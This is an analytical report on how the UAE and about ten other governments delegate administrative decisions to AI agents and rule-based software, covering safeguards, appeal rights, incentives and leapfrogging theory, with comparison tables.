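In April Sheikh Mohammed described AI models as able to carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". That was a description of the technology, but the target also referred to autonomous decisions. In early May the government still wanted models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently", according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*.

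Al Jundi's *Strategic Government Workstream Enhances Readiness to Deploy Agentic AI and Support Decision-Making* reports that by August officials had adopted the principle that "humans lead and Agentic AI enables". This is weak evidence of a retreat, because the principle comes from the part of the project that deals with strategy and policy, where humans would be expected to lead. Nothing shows that it also governs permits or tax. Even if it did, a minister who sets the rules for an agent could claim to lead without any official reviewing individual cases.

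Al Bayan's *Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) uses an Arabic phrase that means "assistant AI", which is milder than the "agentic AI" of English texts. English-speaking investors therefore get a stronger impression of autonomy than Arabic readers do. The Arabic phrase describes the agents launched so far more accurately.

According to Aletihad, the August workshop discussed ways of classifying tasks. Such a classification could specify which decisions an agent may never make alone, but the government doesn't seem to have published one.

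### Safeguards and remedies

The most concrete safeguard is a "control tower" for the whole federal government. The minister says it records what agents do and how they reach decisions, and that AI systems and employees continuously audit these records (Khalil, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). This is better than what many governments have. The Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues studied, for example, could not separate the decision rules from the rest of their code.

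FedAI should make such monitoring easier. Its National AI Gateway gives entities a single secure point of access, so the government could observe agents in one place instead of 50. The strategy also sets a target of running at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems within secure government infrastructure. In November the Cabinet approved a "zero trust" security policy, under which no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network. It also added a section on buying AI to the federal financial rules.

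These measures mainly protect the state against leaks, intruders and agents that don't act as intended, and they protect residents only indirectly. Government employees inspect the records, and official descriptions mention neither outside auditors nor a public algorithm register. A log can show how an agent reached a wrong decision, but it helps the person affected only if someone has a reason to check it.

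Most people in the UAE are foreign nationals, and many need a residence permit to stay. Suppose an AI agent refuses to renew a woman's permit because it has confused her with somebody who owes a fine. She would need to learn the reason, reach an official who can change the decision, and keep her legal status in the meantime. The announcements about Mira and FedAI don't promise any of this, or say whether she would be told that an agent had handled her case.

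A company that disputes a tax assessment can ask the Federal Tax Authority to reconsider it, then go to a disputes committee and finally to court. Presumably it can do the same when the tax auditing agent found the discrepancy. This route would be much harder for a worker whose permit is about to expire than for a company, which is disputing money and probably has an accountant.

Data protection law leaves a larger gap. The 2021 federal law gives people a right to object to automated decisions that have legal consequences or seriously affect them, but it exempts government data and the public authorities that control or process personal data. A resident can therefore use this right against an online shop but not against a federal ministry. The April policy on data sharing includes a promise to safeguard privacy, though such policies don't normally give individuals anything to enforce. The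 UAE has created a federal authority for AI and data, which might eventually close the gap.

Health is a partial exception. In May the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health, which is to cover liability and patients' rights, so the government knows how to include such protections when it sees a need. Bin Bishr, who used to run Dubai's digital agency, Smart Dubai, wants people to remain in control of their AI agents, so there is some concern about control within the Emirati establishment.

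### Judging leaders by speed

For two years the government will assess ministers, directors general and entities partly on how quickly they implement the new standards, how well they adopt the transformation and how well they use AI tools. Training counts towards employees' promotions, appointments and performance reviews. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have created awards for the staff who build the best agents.

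This will probably lead entities to produce many agents quickly, because ministers who might otherwise wait for another department to go first now have a personal reason not to. But the published criteria don't include wrong refusals, successful appeals or the time it takes to correct a mistake. Brazil's INSS left out the same things when it tracked only the share of claims that software closed.

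The April plan includes some safeguards, with a phased introduction and continuous assessment of performance and impact. But each entity's own team sets the indicators, and its head's career depends on them. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs has an even more awkward role, since it runs the project and has also promised to beat the national target. An official there who thinks a service isn't ready would find it hard to say so.

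### What happened to earlier pledges

The UAE has made promises like this before. In 2018 it announced that by 2021 it would move half of government transactions onto blockchain, a shared digital record that is hard to alter. The effort produced some useful services, such as UAE Verify, which uses blockchain to confirm that official documents are genuine. Emirates 24|7 reports that the service covers 45 documents. But the government doesn't seem to have published a count of transactions that would show whether it reached half.

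Dubai's paperless programme, also from 2018, had the simpler goal of ending the emirate government's use of paper for transactions by December 2021. That month Dubai announced complete success and reported that it had saved more than 336 million sheets. Smart Dubai both ran the programme and certified the departments that met the standard, so the certification was not independent. Still, residents could partly check the result, because they would notice if an office asked for a printed form.

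A closer precedent dates from 2013, when the federal government gave itself two years to put its services on mobile phones. In 2015 it reported that it had converted more than 90% of them, but it was counting only priority services that it had selected itself.

Given this record, the government will probably build a good deal by April 2028 and will probably announce that it has met the target. It could do both even if officials still decide nearly every case that matters to residents. To check the announcement, outsiders would need a list of the converted services, the number of cases each handles, and the level at which its agent works.

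## How far have other governments gone?

Albania has an AI "minister", Ukraine wants to be the first "agentic state", and Kazakhstan plans to have 50 AI agents by 2027, according to El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026). None of the three has handed over as much authority as these descriptions suggest. *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"* (2026) reports that Luukas Ilves, co-founder of the Agentic State initiative, knows of hundreds of government agents around the world but says no country has yet transformed its administration with them. Ilves promotes such systems and used to advise a Ukrainian digital minister, so his admission carries some weight.

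### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the portal Albanians use for hundreds of public services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a "minister" and announced that it would take charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged their fists on their desks and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

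Diella's appointment changed its title more than its powers. A presidential decree made Rama personally responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human politician still answers for it. Rama said at the time that ministries would gradually hand tender decisions to Diella.

More than a year later, this has not happened. On 17 November 2026 (*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026), Rama presented a new model of central purchasing. According to the text of the speech in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government was at the point of starting work on the electronic system that Diella will need. Each company is to have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. Diella is also to oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the examination of bids.

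Six days earlier Rama had said the aim was to run procurement entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026). But according to the government's own summary of the November speech, humans will still make the decisions. Both statements can be true if AI does the work at every step and an official signs the result, which would be level 3. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, probably 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

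The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews notes that the government has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. The specifications may matter more than the scoring. If a ministry asks for an ambulance with a feature that only one manufacturer offers, it has chosen the winner before any bids arrive, even if the software scores them neutrally. Albania would need to publish who can change a specification after Diella has checked it, and who can overrule Diella's assessment of a bid.

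The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella and runs e-Albania, has become the subject of a corruption case. In December 2025 its director and deputy director were under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Prosecutors accuse them of helping a criminal group rig the agency's tenders, though Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors have also charged two owners of technology companies. A seizure order covers more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. By August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted, and the investigation was continuing.

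The alleged methods help show what an AI minister could do about corruption. Prosecutors say that members of the group threatened competing companies until they withdrew their complaints, and suspect that one entrepreneur was kidnapped for this purpose. Software that compares bids would record only that a company had withdrawn a complaint. It might detect that one agency's losing bidders withdrew complaints unusually often, which would be valuable, but someone outside that agency would have to receive the warning, and AKSHI cannot credibly be the main check on a system it operates.

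Rama's own figures suggest that Albania improved its procurement by ordinary means before Diella had any part in tenders. Direct negotiations without a competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU. These figures don't measure whether the bidders were really competing.

### Diia.AI and the Ukrainian building inspectorate

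Ukraine's assistant does more than Diella. Diia is the state's app and website for public services, and in September 2025 the digital ministry added Diia.AI, which can complete a service inside a chat, starting with income certificates. By March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant but obtained only about 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). Most users presumably asked a question or just wanted to see what it could do.

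In May the assistant moved into the mobile app. *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, lists three services at launch: residence certificates for adults, residence certificates for children, and payment of traffic fines. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026), the ministry says that 3 million people used the mobile agent in its first month. None of the three services requires Diia.AI to make an administrative decision, because the address is already in the register and someone else has already imposed the fine.

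The newest service provides credit reports. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, explains the steps in *Від цифрової до агентивної держави* (2026), a column for the news site 24 Kanal. The agent checks whether the user still has a free report this year, takes the tax number from verified data, sends the request to the credit bureau and returns the report in the chat. It is a real agent because it carries out several steps using other organisations' systems, but its role is still to relay a request and a document.

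Press coverage has overstated how far this has gone. In June, *Держава більше не чекатиме заяв* (2026), on the site Ukrainianwall, reported that AI would assign people payments without an application, but the ministry had only presented a concept. By August, according to InternetUA (2026), the plan was for the app to suggest programmes to which a person is entitled, with the first such service due by the end of 2026. The agency would still make the decision.

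Customer support is the largest known use of AI in Diia by volume. *A year of AI-driven transformation*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, reports that AI resolves more than 90% of inquiries, in about five seconds each, and has helped over a million people. In June the government also allowed AI to assist staff at its service centres, the news agency UNN (2026) reported. Both uses are at level 1.

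Ukraine has gone further in its state building inspectorate, which gets less attention. *By the end of the year, half of construction permits in Ukraine* (Fedor, 2025) quotes the inspectorate's head as saying in October 2025 that the system processed 24% of all documents without human intervention and automatically registered 40% of notices that work was starting on the simplest class of building. He expected the share to double by the end of that year. A notice for a small house is closer to a registration than to permission for a tower block, although the headline refers to permits. But it can still determine whether somebody may lawfully start to build, so the inspectorate is at level 4 for these cases.

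Ilves credits AI with cutting the time needed to get a building certificate in Ukraine to 15 minutes. Fedor's article does not mention AI, and checks against registers could probably explain much of the time saved. De Novo, which supplies an AI tool that compares plans for harder projects with building codes, says in *Less routine, fewer mistakes* that the tool is being tested and that a human will keep the final decision.

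Ukraine's safeguards for Diia.AI mostly concern data. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini, and Kyslyi writes that Diia masks personal details before a request reaches the cloud model and blocks actions the user has not authorised. These safeguards are about right for a service that fetches documents. If Diia.AI ever decides who receives a payment, masking personal details will not help applicants it wrongly refuses.

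### Disability and social aid in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan uses AI to draft decisions on disability. However, its deputy digital minister has ruled out "AI vice ministers" because office holders carry personal responsibility for their decisions, according to dknews.kz's *Kazakhstan’s Public Service Centres Go Digital*.

primeminister.kz's *AI Increases Objectivity and Speed in Provision of Social Services* (2026) describes how this works. The system analyses a person's medical history and diagnoses and writes a draft decision on the disability group, as "an independent participant" in the examination. By August it had processed 151,000 applications. This is level 3 in one of the hardest cases in public administration.

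A second system helps to assess applicants for targeted social assistance by analysing photos and videos of their homes and advising whether they are in need. It had processed 99,000 applications. The labour minister argues that this reduces subjectivity, and it may do so where a local commission favours its neighbours. But a photograph is weak evidence of poverty. A family may have bought a large television before the father lost his job, and somebody with a tidy flat may be skipping meals. Software would at least make the same mistake about everyone, which is fairer in one sense, but the mistake would be harder to notice.

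The minister gave no error rates. The most informative number would be how often examiners depart from the AI's draft. If they accept 99% of drafts, the AI may be excellent, or the examiners may have stopped reading. Some people still attend disability examinations in person, and in December the government was consulting on an electronic queue for them, according to 365info.kz (2026).

Some Kazakh payments have already reached level 4. In what the ministry calls auto-assignment, the system identifies a recipient, verifies the data and assigns the payment, and the time for certain services has fallen from two days to ten minutes. The system made 12,000 such assignments between July and the August report, compared with a quarter of a million applications in which AI only drafted or recommended. The ministry does not say whether the software uses machine learning or only follows fixed rules.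 For one-off holiday payments, AI prepares the assignment but the local authority decides.

The more visible programme is eGov GPT, a chat assistant for public services. The Times of Central Asia's *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* (2026) reports that it covers 50 services, which account for about 30% of citizens' requests, and that the government wants to reach 70% by the end of the year. It had delivered more than 20,000 services, according to gov.kz's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* (2026). In the same article, an official says the ten most popular services account for 79–80% of all traffic. The 30% and 79–80% figures probably measure different things, because otherwise eGov GPT could not include all ten of those services.

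The results from Kazakhstan's job service call for similar caution. In a July trial, the service sent 39,000 text messages in one region, and 962 people found work. That is about 2.5%, but The Times of Central Asia points out that nobody knows how many would have found a job anyway.

Formally, people check all important decisions. Local authorities make the final decisions on social payments, and the country's AI law lets citizens contest automated decisions, according to the think tank CIRSD. In *ИИ: без греха, но с погрешностью*, Shpakov (2026) reports that Yekaterina Smyshlyaeva, a former member of parliament who worked on the law, says decision-makers use AI at their own risk. This is clear but rather hard on the examiner, who is responsible for every draft she signs, while the ministry that chose the system judges it by speed.

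### Singapore, South Korea and Estonia

In these three countries, officials have excellent AI tools, and older software makes many of the actual decisions.

Around 80% of Singapore's 150,000 public officers use an assistant called Pair Chat, and the government has more than 20,000 custom bots, according to Kyslyi's column *Епоха AI-агентів* (РБК-Україна, 2026). These figures are second-hand, but there is little doubt that Singapore is among the heaviest users. Pair Chat helps officers write and search, which is level 1 at most. Singapore's tax authority reaches level 4 with software that is not especially sophisticated. It tells many employees that they do not need to file a return, computes their tax from employers' data and earlier claims, and sends them a bill, which they can object to if it is wrong.

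South Korea and Estonia are among the seven OECD countries that use AI in all four areas the organisation surveyed, from internal processes to oversight. This breadth is weak evidence of how much they delegate. Korea's welfare ministry combines dozens of kinds of data, such as unpaid insurance and disconnected electricity, to find households that may be in trouble. An automated call can make the first contact, but local officials follow up and decide what help to give. In October 2025 the interior ministry agreed with the internet companies Naver and Kakao to let people obtain certificates and book public facilities by chat. The arrangement resembles Diia.AI, and here too issuing a certificate involves no new decision.

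Ilves believes that Ukraine is ahead of Estonia in several respects, particularly its internal platforms, and says that Estonia has no agentic state app. That seems fair as a comparison of agents, but Estonia could easily be ahead in the share of decisions made without an official. Its unemployment fund grants and refuses benefits automatically, which is a more serious transfer of authority than issuing residence certificates. Since 2019, Estonia has also offered parents family benefits after a birth, which they only have to confirm, although this service isn't called agentic.

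### Shenzhen and Saudi Arabia

Chinese cities hurried to adopt the language model DeepSeek in early 2025. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, presented 70 "AI digital employees", described in some headlines as AI civil servants. They check and draft documents and pass residents' complaints to the right office. Each has a human "guardian", an official who supervises it and answers for its work. The digital employees are therefore tools at levels 1 to 3. Having a named guardian is a good idea because it at least gives residents a specific official to complain about, provided they can find out who it is.

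The best-known Chinese example of AI in government is less autonomous than simpler software that Shenzhen introduced seven years earlier. In 2018 the city began offering "instant approval" to graduates who wanted to register as residents. A program compares the application with official databases and approves it within seconds if everything matches. This is level 4, and the decision is important because household registration in China affects access to schools and other services. The city has since extended the method to several hundred matters, including business registration.

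Saudi Arabia shows a similar contrast. Its data and AI authority, SDAIA, and the state-owned company Humain have attracted attention for models and data centres, while ordinary administration runs through platforms such as Absher, the interior ministry's app. Residents can use it to renew documents, and employers can use it to obtain exit and re-entry visas for foreign staff, often immediately. The Citizen Account programme, which a count of AI agents would miss, pays monthly support to households containing roughly ten million people. It calculates eligibility from information that households submit and other agencies' records confirm, and households can file objections. These systems are probably at level 4, but officials publish too little about how many cases a person reviews to be certain.

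### The United Kingdom

Parlex and Consult, the British government's best-known AI tools, help civil servants with reading and do not decide anyone's case. Parlex finds what members of parliament have said about a subject, so that ministers can prepare. Consult sorts responses to public consultations. According to Kyslyi's column, Consult has saved more than £500,000 so far and is expected to save £20 million a year at full scale.

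An assistant for people who use public services is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build it for the GOV.UK website, starting with advice for jobseekers. The welfare department also uses machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for benefit advances. An official decides on each one, which is level 2, with the usual risk that the flag influences the official.

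Far more people encounter automated decisions when they travel. Visitors to Britain who don't need a visa must obtain an electronic travel authorisation, and most of those who apply through the app get an automatic answer within minutes. The United States has run a similar system, ESTA, since 2008. Together these schemes cover many millions of people a year. A British refusal cannot be appealed, although the traveller may apply for a visa and have an officer look at the case. That takes three weeks, which is tolerable for a tourist but little help to someone who needs to reach a dying parent within days.

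### The United States after the staff cuts

The US federal government reported 3,611 uses of AI in 56 agencies for 2025, according to Kyslyi's column. Of these, 445 (about 12%) were "high-impact", which in federal rules means that the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. These uses therefore need the most supervision. The column describes them as having a high impact on efficiency, which appears to be a misunderstanding.

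Benefits agencies mainly use AI to prepare files. The Social Security Administration uses a tool to find relevant passages in disability claimants' medical records, and the Department of Veterans Affairs uses software to collect evidence for claims. Examiners decide the claims, so this is level 1, although the passages the software selects can influence them.

Authorising medical treatment is closer to real delegation. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help review whether certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, are necessary. As a safeguard, a licensed clinician must make any recommendation to refuse payment. But the clinician works for a company that earns a share of the money Medicare saves through refusals. This incentive may matter more than how good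 the AI is.

The US government has also begun using AI in rulemaking. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had an AI tool to help it eliminate half of some 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of regulation, and an employee there said it sometimes misread the law. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the transport department planned to draft regulations with Gemini.

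Using AI to draft a regulation may transfer more discretion than automating a thousand permits, even though drafting is not an administrative decision. The Dutch student grants showed how much power comes with setting definitions, and here a language model proposes them. The public can comment on most proposed federal rules before they take effect, which is a proper check if officials read the comments. The check would be weaker if officials also left AI to sort the comments, as British officials can with Consult.

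Meanwhile, the government is losing staff. More than 300,000 employees left in 2025, far more than it hired. The tax service lost about a quarter of its workforce, and Social Security set out to shrink from 57,000 employees to 50,000. Most of the cuts came through buyouts, dismissals and a hiring freeze before agencies looked for software to cope with the work, so AI does not explain most of the losses.

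The cuts probably both encourage and hinder delegation to AI. An office with too few examiners has a strong reason to accept a machine's recommendations, so a system can drift from level 2 towards level 4 without any announcement or change in the law. But agencies have also lost people who could build and test such systems. In March 2025 the administration closed 18F, a team that helped other agencies build digital services. The overall effect on the speed of delegation is uncertain, but human review will probably become less thorough, because examiners with more files have less time for each.

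### Titles, launches and volumes

In at least three of these ten cases, observers have mistaken a title or launch for a transfer of authority. Albania's AI minister, Diella, has not awarded a contract, Ukraine's self-assigning payments were a concept, and Shenzhen's AI employees work under human guardians. Ilves regards the race to be first as mostly marketing. That marketing does harm because it draws scrutiny to Diella, while Kazakhstan's disability drafts, which affect far more people, get very little.

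Governments automate the most decisions in tax calculations, travel authorisations, cash transfers and simple registrations. Fixed rules, rather than newer AI, decide most of these cases, and few governments publish how many are decided without an official seeing them. Among newer AI systems, Kazakhstan's have the most substantial known caseload in matters that settle people's rights. The key figure there is the share of the AI's drafts that officials change.

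The levels in the table are estimates based on what each system does, and a higher number does not mean better administration.

| Government | What is live | Level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | Chatbot on e-Albania; AI procurement not yet built | 1 | Rama is responsible; no detailed audit plan for tenders |
| Ukraine | Diia.AI certificates and fine payments; automatic registration of simple building notices | 1; 4 for the notices | Digital ministry limits the agent; building inspectorate runs the notices |
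| Kazakhstan | Drafts on disability, recommendations on social aid, some automatic payments | 2 or 3; 4 for the payments | Examiners and local authorities; citizens can contest |
| Saudi Arabia | Absher documents and visas; Citizen Account payments | Probably 4 | Agencies themselves; households can object to payment decisions |
| Singapore | Pair Chat for officials; tax bills without a return | 1; 4 for tax | Officials; taxpayers can object |
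| South Korea | Detection of households in need; tender drafting | 1 to 3 | Officials decide |
| Estonia | Automatic unemployment benefit | 4 | Applicants can challenge afterwards |
| China (Shenzhen) | AI "employees" in Futian; instant approvals | 1 to 3; 4 for the approvals | Named guardians for the "employees" |
| United Kingdom | Consult and Parlex; fraud flags; travel authorisations | 1 or 2; 4 for most authorisations | Officials; no appeal for travellers |
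| United States | Tools for benefit files; Medicare trial; rule drafting | 1 to 3; 4 for many travel authorisations | Examiners and company clinicians; public comment on rules |

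## Can countries that start late overtake the leaders?

Kazakhstan and the Gulf states put their administrations online later than Denmark and Estonia did, but they now have some of the world's most ambitious plans for AI in government. One possible explanation is leapfrogging, in which a country skips a generation of technology that earlier adopters built, and so catches up with or passes them. Economists developed the idea to explain the rise of national industries, and it only partly fits public administration.

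### The advantages of starting late

The classic argument comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that a backward country may develop differently precisely because it is backward, so he called Karl Marx's claim that less developed countries will follow the path of advanced industrial ones a half-truth. England could rely on free markets. Germany started later and lacked capital, so it created large banks to supply it. In Russia, which was even further behind, the state supplied much of the capital.

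Fishlow's (2003) review of Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* reduces the theory to four hypotheses, two of which apply easily to digital government. One is that a country that sees what others have achieved comes under political pressure to invent substitutes for whatever it lacks. The other is that the further behind a country is, the more it depends on state direction and on advanced technology from abroad. A prime minister who sets a two-year deadline and brings in foreign cloud companies to help meet it roughly fits both.

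Fishlow also thinks the theory neglects the question of who controls the interventionist state and doesn't adequately cover the many countries that stayed behind. The second gap is serious because a theory based mostly on countries that caught up will make backwardness look more useful than it is.

*Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) turns Gerschenkron's idea into a formal model. Firms in a country behind the technological frontier can improve quickly by adopting what others have invented, but this advantage shrinks as the country catches up. In the long run, every country improves at the same rate as the frontier. How far behind a country remains depends on its schools, managers, institutions and credit markets, and on how well the frontier technology suits local needs.

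Suppose, as a simplification, that the frontier improves by 3% a year and a follower adopts a tenth of what it lacks each year. Once the frontier is 30% ahead, the follower also improves by 3% a year (a tenth of 30%), so the gap stays at 30%. If better training let the follower adopt a fifth each year, the gap would narrow to 15% but never close. In this model, starting late helps a country catch up but doesn't let it overtake the leaders.

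### Why a leader might fall behind

To explain overtaking, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1991), in *Leapfrogging*, add a reason for the leader to stand still. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. The leading country has long experience with an old technology and uses it very well.
2. A new technology appears. At first it is no better than the old one in experienced hands, so the leader has no reason to switch.
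3. A lagging country has less experience with the old technology, and its lower wages allow it to enter the market with the new one.
4. If the new technology eventually proves more productive, the lagging country takes the lead.

A leading government could make a sensible choice about AI and still fall behind. Suppose an AI agent decides 97% of benefit claims correctly. An agency whose old software gets 99% right would be foolish to replace it, while an agency whose overworked clerks get 85% right would gain a lot by switching. The second agency would then learn to run AI agents years before the first.

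But the mechanism fits government less well than industry. A slow government doesn't lose its customers to a fast one, because a resident of Copenhagen cannot have her taxes assessed more cheaply in Astana. Also, while low wages help the lagging country enter the new market in industry, they reduce what a government saves by automating its clerks' work.

The argument also holds only if experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one. In administration, much of it carries over. Old systems can slow a rich state down, but the data in them also give it a head start. Estonia, for example, linked its registers so that rule-based software could use them, and an AI agent would need the same registers.

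Steinmueller (2001), in *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries*, argues that before a country can skip a stage, it needs people who can absorb the technology, access to equipment and know-how, complementary capabilities, and the ability to fit the technology into services people want. Steinmueller concludes that the benefits are "far from automatic or costless" and that the scope for leapfrogging differs between technologies and countries.

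For government AI, the second condition is now much easier to meet, because a ministry almost anywhere can rent a capable language model. The complementary capabilities are harder to get.

### What AI needs underneath it

The main objection to leapfrogging with AI is that late starters often lack the shared digital systems it depends on. Administering a benefit requires identifying the applicant, checking her income, paying her, and contacting her if something goes wrong. A language model cannot do any of this without identity records, registers, a payment system and a network.

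Many countries lack shared digital infrastructure for public services. The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025), which covers 197 economies, found that 59% used digital identity for public services. Only 46 economies, or 23%, had a common technical design, common rules for connecting systems and a shared platform for exchanging data, and used all three effectively. An AI agent that works across agencies needs roughly that combination.

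AI could help build some of the foundations. A model that reads scanned documents might turn a room full of paper land titles into a searchable register much faster than typists could. That would be leapfrogging, because the country would skip decades of manual data entry. A voice assistant could also help people who can't read a form. But no model can recover a birth that nobody recorded, and a model could copy thousands of old mistakes into the new register, where they would look more reliable than they did on paper.

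### Mobile money, India and Togo

Mobile money is the best-known success. M-Pesa, which the telephone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, lets people store and send money by text message and withdraw cash from a local shopkeeper. Suri and Jack (2016) report in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that 96% of Kenyan households had at least one user, and estimate that M-Pesa lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty.

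Kenya skipped bank branches, which most rural Kenyans had never had within easy reach, but M-Pesa still relied on the existing phone network and on thousands of shopkeepers to handle the cash. In South Africa, where most adults already had bank accounts, M-Pesa attracted few users and closed in 2016. Regulation also played a part, but the contrast with Kenya fits the second step in Brezis and colleagues' argument, that a new technology has less appeal where the old one works.

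India built its foundations unusually fast instead of skipping them. Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to fingerprints and iris scans, began in 2010 and covered a billion people by 2016. That year India also launched UPI, a system for instant payments between banks, which handled about 20 billion payments a month by late 2025. D'Silva and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The design of digital financial infrastructure* that the share of Indian adults with a bank account rose as much in seven years as it would normally have in almost half a century.

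The half-century figure is only a rough guide because it is projected from how account ownership usually rises with income. Many of the accounts also went unused at first. A World Bank survey found that nearly half of India's account holders had not used their account in the year before the 2017 interviews.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested identity technology for benefits in two large experiments in India. *Building State Capacity* (2016) found that biometric cards in Andhra Pradesh made welfare payments faster and reduced theft, and that people did not lose access to the programme. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* covers a later reform in Jharkhand, where the government required people to prove their identity through Aadhaar to collect subsidised food. Corruption fell there too, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some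 point.

Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand used similar technology, but people in Andhra Pradesh without a working card could still receive their money the old way, while Jharkhand was much stricter. So the harm came largely from how the state treated people who failed the check, which a government can change without new software.

Togo's case is the closest to AI in public administration. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people through mobile money during the pandemic. The government had no register of poor households, so it first used the occupations in a recently updated voter roll to find informal workers. More than half a million people received money.

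For the rural phase, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers, who describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022). They used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons (small districts). They then interviewed thousands of phone users about living conditions and trained a model to predict poverty from phone use, such as the number and timing of calls. The model scored all other subscribers, and those it predicted to be the poorest were eligible for payments when they registered. Well over 100,000 people benefited.

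In the study, the phone model wrongly left out 4 to 21% fewer poor people than simply choosing poor areas, which was the realistic alternative. It would have left out 9 to 35% more than a full register of households, which Togo did not have. The model still missed roughly half of the people in the target group. It was the best option available that year, but it would not be a good way to run a permanent benefit.

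Coverage was also limited, because the model had no calls to analyse for anyone without a phone. About 65% of individuals owned a phone, although 85% of households had at least one. The poorest people are the least likely to own a phone.

Togo's 2020 program was apparently level 4 on the five-level scale, with a learned model deciding who qualified. One of the world's poorest countries handed a serious decision to machine learning when most rich governments would not have considered it. Togo could do so because it had a voter roll, a phone network, mobile money, outside experts and donors, and because it faced an emergency in which waiting for better data would have left people hungry. Those conditions are hard to reproduce in a normal year.

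### Failed projects and shallow use

Success stories spread more easily than accounts of abandoned software. Richard Heeks tried to correct for this in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), estimating that 35% of e-government projects in developing countries failed totally, meaning the government never used the system or abandoned it at once. Another 50% failed partly because they missed major goals or caused serious unwanted effects, and only 15% succeeded.

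The estimate is more than twenty years old and rests on a limited number of reported cases. Governments in rich countries also abandon many projects, so it doesn't prove that late starters do worse. Heeks's explanation has held up better than his percentages. He blames the gap between the conditions a system's designers assume and those in the office that receives it. Designers may assume accurate data, trained staff and a steady budget. An imported AI agent designed for a clean population register would create the same kind of gap.

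A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) examines 25 technologies over two centuries. It measures how long each took to reach a country after its invention (the adoption lag) and how widely people used it once it arrived (the intensity of use). Poor countries have been catching up on adoption lag, because new technologies now reach them much sooner than the steam engine or the telegraph did, but they have fallen further behind rich countries in intensity of use.

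An older World Bank study also suggests that new technologies are less likely to spread widely in developing countries. According to NextBillion's *The Limits of Leapfrogging*, the study found that 23 of 28 technologies that had reached at least 5% of the market in rich countries went on to pass 50%. In developing countries, only 6 of 67 did. The difference is too large to dismiss, although some of the 67 may have had less time to spread.

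The adoption lag for AI in government may almost disappear, since a ministry in Lomé can connect a chatbot to its website in the same week as one in Copenhagen. But past experience suggests that late starters will struggle to use AI as intensively as the leaders, as measured by the share of decisions they automate.

### What the two rankings measure

The United Nations and the World Bank both compare digital government across nearly all countries. Neither counts automated decisions, but their results help show which late starters are catching up on the digital foundations.

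The UN's E-Government Development Index averages three scores, for online services, telecommunications and human capital. The *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024), from UN DESA, the department that runs the survey, describes the method. For the online services score, 261 researchers, most of them volunteers, inspected government websites using 183 questions. Two researchers checked each country independently, giving most features one point if they could find them and none if they could not. Reviewers settled larger disagreements. The other two scores mostly use data from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies.

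Governments also fill in a questionnaire, which 110 of them returned in 2024. UN staff use it to find the right websites and to check or supplement results. The online services score therefore depends mainly on what outsiders can see. They can confirm that a website offers building permits, but they have no data on how many people apply there or what happens to the applications.

Some of the labels are misleading too. In 2024 the human capital score included a new measure of "e-government literacy", which UN DESA derived from features of government websites, such as a search function and live chat, rather than from a test of people's skills.

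The overall average can also hide large differences, as these scores from 2024 show.

| | Online services | Telecommunications | Human capital | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Libya | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| European average | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

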